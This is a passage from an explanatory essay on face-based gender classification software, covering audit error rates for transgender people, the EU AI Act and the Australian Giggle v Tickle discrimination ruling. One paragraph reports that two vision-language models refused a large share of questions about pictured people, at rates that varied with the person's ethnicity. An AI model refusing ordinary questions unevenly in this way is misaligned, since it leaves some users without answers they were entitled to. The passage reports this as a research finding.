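| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
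| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The services were about twelve times as likely to be wrong about a transgender man as about someone who used #man, and about seven times as likely to be wrong about a transgender woman as about someone who used #woman. With 350 photographs in each group, chance cannot explain gaps this large. The researchers entered the zeros in the last column without measuring them, because no service could return a correct answer, as in the invented example of 100 non-binary people.

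Some people who use #man or #woman may be transgender, so the first two columns are not strictly a comparison group. People who post selfies under a gender hashtag choose pictures in which they like how they look, and passport photographs might give different results. The clear pictures probably made the software more accurate, since it would do worse with everyone on images from a shop camera.

The researchers also read the captions. One user wrote in capitals that nobody should use "girl" or "she" for them, but every service labelled the photograph female. A transgender woman complained that she had spent an hour getting ready and someone in a shop had still called her "sir". Three of the services also labelled her male. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that a correct label could please a transgender person who has had a bad day, but they expect the frequent errors to add to the slights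 people already get from strangers. None of these users had seen the labels, so these effects are reasonable predictions rather than findings.

### Whether the software detects sex

A defender of the services could reply that their outputs, "male" and "female", are words for sex. If the software detects sex, then "female" is the correct answer for a transgender man, and the audit counted correct answers as errors. This is somewhat plausible, since models can predict recorded sex even from photographs of the retina, which styling doesn't affect.

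High accuracy on most people can't show whether the software detects sex or gender, because the two agree in most people and a detector of either would do well. People whose sex and gender differ are more informative, just as the Hopkins team learned most from patients whose traits conflicted with their upbringing. The next table scores the same audit results once against sex and once against gender, assuming that the posters' hashtags were accurate and that their birth records listed the other sex.

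| Hashtag | Label matched the person's gender | Label matched the sex recorded at birth |
|---|---|---|
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 29.5% |

If the services were meant to detect sex at birth, they were wrong about most transgender people in the sample, which is worse than chance. Defenders of the software therefore can't excuse its errors on transgender people by saying that it detects sex and works as intended.

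A weaker claim is more plausible: perhaps the software picks up the sex traits a face has now, which hormones can alter. Testosterone gives many transgender men beards, which could explain why the software labelled most of them male. But Microsoft's service labelled a bearded transgender man female. Make-up and hair, which are not sex traits, also seem to matter. Amazon gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom its service might label female. The software appears to measure how closely a face, with its styling, resembles faces that people have labelled male or female. This resemblance is a good proxy for both sex and gender in most people, but an unreliable one for either when the two differ.

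Neither audit identified intersex people. The software would probably label a woman with complete androgen insensitivity "female", as her birth record does, because testosterone had no effect on her face.

It's also hard to say that a product works as intended when its maker has not said what it is for. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that companies typically do not document whether they are classifying sex or gender identity. Most services in the 2019 audit called the field "gender" but returned words for sex. Clarifai was the clearest, calling the field "gender appearance" and returning "masculine" or "feminine". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, replied to the criticism of Rekognition by saying that the service could report "the gender of a face", which leaves open whether it meant sex or gender identity.

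Amazon now states more explicitly that Rekognition predicts male or female from how a face looks in a particular image. It says nobody should use the prediction to determine a person's gender identity or to inform decisions about rights or access to services. A transport company that used Rekognition to decide who gets a discount would be going against this advice.

### Companies that stopped and companies that did not

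Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020 and replaced them with words such as "person". A spokesperson said that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. This is too strong as a statement about averages, because the services in the audit were right about 98 per cent of the people who used #man or #woman. It is correct about any particular person, since nobody can tell from a photograph whether that person is one of the exceptions. Google had less to remove than its rivals, because its service never had a separate gender classifier for faces.

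Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers could not use these features from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft said it was concerned about misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Its doubts about whether such inferences were valid at all were about emotion, not gender.

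Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people. The exception is consistent with its general policy because a blind user who wants to know who has walked into the room is asking what a sighted person would see. Here appearance is itself the information the user wants, rather than a proxy for gender. The app can still be wrong about a stranger, as a sighted person can.

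Other companies still sell software that labels faces by gender. The sample result in AWS's *detect-faces*, a guide for programmers, labels a face "Male" with a confidence of 99.57. Alibaba Cloud's *DetectImageFaces*, updated in January 2026, lists gender next to age, emotion and attractiveness. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace*, updated in May 2026, reports gender as a number and does not define it. In its sample result, the gender of a person wearing a mask is 99.

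AWS recommends the prediction mainly for statistics about groups, such as the share of women among a site's users. This is the most defensible use. If the software mislabels 2 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women, the errors nearly cancel and the total is about right. But they cancel only when the software mislabels similar numbers of men and women. Suppose a shop's customers are 500 darker-skinned men and 500 darker-skinned women, and the software mislabels 31 per cent of the women, as in the audit of Amazon's earlier version, and none of the men. The shop's report would show 345 women and 655 men, and the owner might order stock accordingly.

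### Asking a general-purpose model

General image models can now classify faces by gender, so a company that withdraws its gender classifier no longer makes the ability unavailable. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues got 95.5 per cent accuracy from CLIP without training it on any faces labelled for gender, by comparing photographs with sentences about men and women. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports about 99 per cent on a collection of photographs with gender annotations, using small classifiers trained on the numerical features that several general models produce. The labels in such models come from captions people wrote for pictures, so no one decided how to define the categories.

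People can also ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary language and could in principle reply that it doesn't know. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested whether four of these models do. They generated pictures of faceless or hidden figures at work in 15 occupations, about 60 for each, and a person discarded any that showed signs of gender. They first asked each model to describe what the person was doing, then to guess "male or female" in one word.

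In response to the open question, three of the four models almost always wrote the neutral "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, usually male, as it did for 80 per cent of the delivery drivers. The one-word question removed the neutral option, and the models mostly answered "male".

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of the four models |
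|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

Gender stereotypes would explain the models' predictions for firefighters but not for hairdressers. In one case, a model generated the statement that people typically associate flower shops with women, then predicted that the florist was male. Make-up artist was the only occupation for which all four models predicted female.

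The researchers also compared the models' internal representation of each image patch with lists of words for men and women. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the representation was closer to the words for women, even though the model's answer was "male". The female signal peaked in the middle of the network and faded before the output, while the male signal kept growing until the output. Changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink weakened the male signal considerably.

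The figures had no gender, so the results show the models' default answer, not an error rate. Some of that default may come from the pictures, which another AI model drew. A figure can have a broad, male-looking build without any single feature that would lead an annotator to discard the picture. The four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, the neutral answers depended on the wording of the question, and a programmer who needs to fill a field with "male" or "female" will use wording that forces a choice.

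Refusals are also unreliable. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six vision-language models refused to answer questions about a pictured person, though not specifically about gender. Four refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time. Qwen2-VL refused for 35 to 51 per cent of pictures and Phi-3.5-Vision for 49 to 65 per cent, depending on the ethnic group of the person shown. Whether someone gets a label can therefore depend on the company's choice of model and the person's ethnicity.

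Researchers who test these models also tend to keep the two categories. *Refusal as Silence* (2024), a study of gender differences in such responses, used prompts written in the voices of people of different races and genders, some of them transgender or non-binary. Every persona had to give the gender of the person in a photograph as 0 for female or 1 for male, which Keyes would have counted as binary.

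### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti note that someone who misgenders a stranger can apologise and correct themselves, but a person mislabelled by software usually cannot object. They propose a classifier that shows the user its prediction and gives them five seconds to change it to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The user's answer overrides the prediction, which stands if they don't respond.

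The training data has only male and female labels, so the software would at first misclassify every non-binary person. Users could choose to contribute their photographs and corrections, and the developers would update the program, perhaps once a year, when it had become accurate enough. In earlier attempts to collect such pictures, researchers took photographs of transgender people from social networks without their consent. One of these collections is no longer available.

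One objection is that people could lie. For example, a man could declare himself a woman to get a cheaper ticket. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that nobody should use gender recognition to grant or refuse anything, so people would gain nothing by lying. This restriction would also rule out the Berlin machines and apps that check selfies before admitting women, which became notorious through an Australian court case. It is sensible whether or not the software accepts corrections, because it removes most of the harm that a wrong label can do.

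A harder objection to answer is that a company that gives the user the last word could ask in the first place. Asking costs less than training a network and is right more often, and a company that doesn't need the answer need not ask at all. Correction works only where the person has a screen in front of them, and Quaresmini and Zanotti concede that it suits little besides phone apps. It can't help people who pass a camera in a shopping centre, who are the most likely to be labelled without knowing it. The five-second limit also means that anyone who looks away or rejects every label on the list is left with the software's guess, as if they had agreed to it.

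The proposal is instead useful because it treats the label as a claim the person can dispute. European data protection law already does this in part, as the Hungarian asylum register case, *Deldits*, showed. A company that stores a guessed gender under a customer's name would have trouble arguing that the guess is more reliable than the customer's own account.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls software that sorts people by their faces or other bodily data "biometric categorisation", and its preamble mentions sex as one possible category. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned using such software to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sex or gender identity, so it stops a shop from using a camera to guess which customers are gay but not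 which are women.

Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required anyone who uses biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for detecting crime. A ticket machine that guessed passengers' gender would need to carry a notice. Its definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are technically necessary to another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product on screen.

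The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that categorise people biometrically by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, so on the plain wording a program that labels faces male or female is high-risk. But the preamble describes the category in terms of the data that privacy law treats as specially sensitive, which includes health and sexual orientation but not sex. A company that sells such a program could cite the preamble to argue that it isn't high-risk, even though a regulator could rely on the wording of the rule.

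An amendment postponed the high-risk duties for this kind of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the duties cover gender classifiers, makers will have to check their training data for bias, allow for human oversight, and tell customers what the system is for and how accurate it is, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. For anyone to judge that accuracy, a company would have to state whether its system predicts sex, gender or appearance.

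## Giggle v Tickle, a women-only app that screened selfies

Giggle for Girls was an Australian social app for women. Sall Grover, its founder and chief executive, wanted a place where women could chat and post without men. To join, a user gave her phone number and took a selfie, and software judged from her face in the photo whether she was female. In 2021 Giggle admitted and later removed Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman. She sued, and the judges had to examine both the automated check and the human review behind it.

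### The software and the reviewer

The Federal Court of Australia's appeal ruling, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), describes how Giggle checked selfies with another company's software, Kairos. If Kairos classified a face as female, the user got in at once. Otherwise, a message told her to try again, and she could send a different picture.

Grover chose a setting with a stated accuracy of 94 per cent, below the software's maximum reliability, because she did not want poor photographs to keep women out. A looser setting also lets in more men, so Grover and others at Giggle later looked through the selfies the software had accepted and blocked a substantial number of those users.

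This second check is hard to do well. Suppose 900 women and 100 men apply, and the software turns away 2 per cent of the women and lets in 20 per cent of the men. The reviewer then has 902 faces to look at, and 20 of them are men. If she mistakes one woman in 50 for a man, she will block about 18 women to remove those 20 men.

The review could also correct the software only when it had let a man in. Giggle got no notice when the software rejected a woman, so its staff had no reason to look at her picture unless she wrote to them. Users whom the staff blocked could not use the app's contact form and had to find an email address. Grover testified that she would then look at the selfie, restore the account if the person looked female, refuse if the person looked male, and ask for another photograph if she was unsure. Since Grover did most of the reviewing herself, blocked users were usually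 appealing to the person who had blocked them, on the same evidence.

### Tickle's admission and removal

Tickle had identified as a woman since about 2017 and had surgery in 2019. In 2020 Queensland reissued her birth certificate with her sex listed as female. She joined Giggle in February 2021, when the software accepted her selfie. She opened the app now and then, found few people to talk to and posted nothing.

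Around September a person at Giggle, probably Grover, looked at Tickle's selfie and overrode the software. Grover did not remember doing it, but she was going through many selfies quickly. "I would have seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked," she testified.

Neither the software's judgment nor Grover's was good evidence of anything except how Tickle looked. The software had a setting meant to let doubtful faces through, and Grover took only a quick look. Two of the appeal judges, who saw the selfie, thought that Tickle's hair and clothing presented her as a woman but that some of her features might seem at odds with that.

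On 4 October Tickle emailed to ask why she could not use the app, and signed the message "Roxy". Grover apologised the same day and promised to look into it personally. Once she had Tickle's phone number, she used it to find the selfie and, in her words, "saw a male person". Grover blocked the number on her father's advice, and later said the calls and texts had made her feel scared and harassed. Tickle wrote several more times and got no answer.

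Tickle complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission in December 2021, and Giggle declined to take part in conciliation. Tickle sued a year later. By then Grover had taken the app offline, partly, she said, because men had flooded it and left one-star reviews. She said it would stay closed until she was certain the law allowed her to exclude all "males", in which she included transgender women.

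### Direct and indirect discrimination

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act bars businesses from discriminating against customers on several grounds, including gender identity, which Parliament added in 2013. The Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance and mannerisms.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages people with that trait. In September 2026, for example, a tribunal in New South Wales found indirect discrimination in a routine staff check that asked job applicants for any previous names. A transgender employee had to reveal former female names to a member of the interview panel. The tribunal awarded A$35,000, according to Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a legal blog post that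 disagrees with the ruling. A business can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule as reasonable, but it can't defend direct discrimination that way.

In August 2024 the trial judge found that Giggle had discriminated indirectly by requiring users to look like cisgender women (women whose gender identity matches the sex registered at their birth), which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He awarded Tickle A$10,000. He rejected her claim of direct discrimination because Grover had thought she was looking at a man, and Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender.

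On 15 May 2026 three appeal judges, Perry, Abraham and Kennett, ruled that Grover and Giggle had discriminated directly by removing Tickle and then refusing to let her back. The Act covers worse treatment because of a characteristic that people of a given gender identity generally have, or are generally thought to have. Abraham and Kennett identified this characteristic as "male facial features". Grover had removed Tickle because of those features, so Tickle did not need to prove that Grover knew she was transgender.

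Perry gave practical reasons for the same conclusion. Strangers judge a person's gender from appearance, and transgender people should not have to disclose their history before the law protects them. If the law required knowledge, someone who regarded every transgender woman as a man could claim never to have discriminated against one.

Grover's lawyers replied that Grover would have removed any man, so she had treated Tickle no worse than anyone else who looked male. This argument depends on comparing Tickle with a man who tried to join. The judges instead compared her with a cisgender woman, whom Grover would have treated better. Perry reasoned that comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the treatment she was complaining about.

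Abraham and Kennett saw a difficulty with this, because if Tickle was a man, her sex would explain her removal just as well as her gender identity did. They therefore had to decide whether she was a woman, and held that she was, in the ordinary meaning of the word. They relied partly on a 1993 pension case in which judges of the same court said that a person who had had sex reassignment surgery could properly be called female. Their reasoning is more convincing than Perry's on this point, because it is hard to choose the comparison without first deciding who counts as a woman.

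The appeal judges raised the award to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for conduct that had made the injury worse. The incidents in dispute included Grover's laughter in the witness box at a candle bearing a demeaning caricature of Tickle. Tickle had asked for at least A$40,000.

### Grover's case for a women-only app

Grover holds that sex at birth is the only valid basis for calling someone a man or a woman. She first planned to admit transgender women who had had surgery, but by about June 2020 Giggle's policy excluded all transgender women. The trial judge accepted that her belief was genuine and that she did not act from malice. In IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling*, she said she was defending women's access to spaces and services "based on biological sex, not gender identity".

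Grover's main legal defence was that Giggle helped to make women equal to men. The Act allows "special measures" that promote substantive equality, meaning equality in practice and not just in form, for listed groups, starting with "men and women". It also says that taking a special measure is not discrimination under several other sections, including one on gender identity. Her lawyers argued that a measure for any of the listed groups was a defence to a claim under any of those sections.

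The judges instead matched the lists item by item. On their reading, a measure for equality between men and women is a defence only to sex discrimination claims, and Tickle had claimed gender identity discrimination. Abraham and Kennett conceded that Grover's reading was more natural if the sentence stood alone, but rejected it because it would allow a women-only swimming class to ban lesbians. Perry added the example of a landlord who reserves flats for women but refuses all intersex women.

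Law and Religion Australia calls this reading of the section deeply flawed, because Parliament had said that special measures were a defence against every kind of discrimination claim. The swimming example is a good reason to reject so broad a defence, but it doesn't fully answer Grover, because a class that bans lesbians excludes some of the women it is meant to help, while in her view an app that excludes transgender women excludes no women.

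The judges did not decide whether Giggle was a special measure, so a women-only app that admits transgender women might still use that defence against a man who complains of sex discrimination.

### What a face check does to other women

Giggle's rule was based on sex at birth, but the app screened applicants by their faces. Grover testified that it was open to transgender men and to non-binary people who were female at birth, and that many applicants who did not look conventionally feminine had stayed. But people who met the rule still had to pass the checks. The results in the last column of this table are inferred from how the checks worked and how each condition affects the face.

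| Person | Sex recorded at birth | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity | F | admitted |
| Woman with classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia and visible facial hair | F | uncertain |
| Woman with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency who had a male-type puberty | F | probably refused |
| Transgender man with a beard | F | probably refused |
| Transgender woman whose face looks typically female | M | admitted |

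The three people in the middle rows met Giggle's rule, but the checks could have kept them out. Grover would have asked for another photograph if a face seemed ambiguous. That might help a woman with a badly lit picture, but a woman whose face looks masculine in any photograph would have to tell the company about her medical history or send it documents. Even a birth certificate would not prove that she met Grover's rule, since Tickle's also says female.

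Most of those wrongly refused would be women with no medical condition, because they far outnumber women who have one. Earlier audits of other companies' software had found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women, so a similar check could turn them away more often than other women.

A woman whom Giggle removed for looking masculine could probably sue under the same law as Tickle. The Act protects gender-related appearance "with or without regard to" a person's sex at birth, and Perry noted that the definition isn't necessarily limited to transgender people. A woman with a DSD might also rely on intersex status, which the Act protects separately. No such woman was a party to the case, so the judges did not rule on either claim.

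The ruling also leaves open how the law treats a rejection made by software alone. Judging by the 2019 audit of face-labelling services, an app that welcomed transgender women but used such software would refuse them much more often than other women. That looks like indirect discrimination, because the same check applies to everyone, and the company could try to show that the check was reasonable. The appeal judges did not need to consider this, because Kairos had accepted Tickle and Grover made the decisions they found unlawful.

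### The High Court and the questions left open

On 10 September 2026, Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused Grover permission to appeal, saying there was "no reason to doubt" the appeal judges' reading of the special-measures section. Tickle's win therefore stands, but a refusal of this kind sets no precedent, as Law and Religion Australia explains. The appeal ruling binds lower federal judges, while state courts may depart from it if they have good reason.

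The High Court did not say what "sex" means in the Act, because Grover's application focused on special measures. Perry had found it unnecessary to settle the word's meaning. Abraham and Kennett had decided only that Tickle was a woman for the purpose of her claim, and left open whether someone who had not had surgery would also qualify. They disagreed with the trial judge's view that her birth certificate was enough by itself, because a state's register cannot control the meaning of a federal law.

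The UK Supreme Court had reached a different result in *For Women Scotland*, but it was interpreting a different statute. In 2013 the Australian Parliament deleted the definitions of "man" and "woman" from its statute so that nobody would interpret them so narrowly as to exclude, for example, a transgender woman from protection.

The ruling does not make every exclusion of transgender women unlawful. The Act has exemptions for some sports and for services that only one sex can use, but Grover did not rely on them. Organisations can also ask the Human Rights Commission for an exemption. In 2023 the Commission refused one to the Lesbian Action Group, which wanted to hold events without transgender women. The group lost before a tribunal, but in April 2026 a Federal Court judge allowed its challenge.

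Critics of the Giggle ruling say it leaves women without spaces of their own. ADF International's *Australian court dismisses appeal to uphold biological reality* (2026), a statement by a group that opposed the ruling, called it a blow to women-only spaces. Grover said she would leave Australia, according to The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*. The opposition's spokeswoman on women, Melissa McIntosh, had called in May for a review of the Act.

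Equality Australia, which represents LGBTIQ+ people, supported Tickle in the appeal. The Sex Discrimination Commissioner formally appeared for neither party, but the judges adopted much of her argument that help for one protected group should not permit discrimination against another. According to Law and Religion Australia, the quickest way to change the law now is for Parliament to amend the Act.
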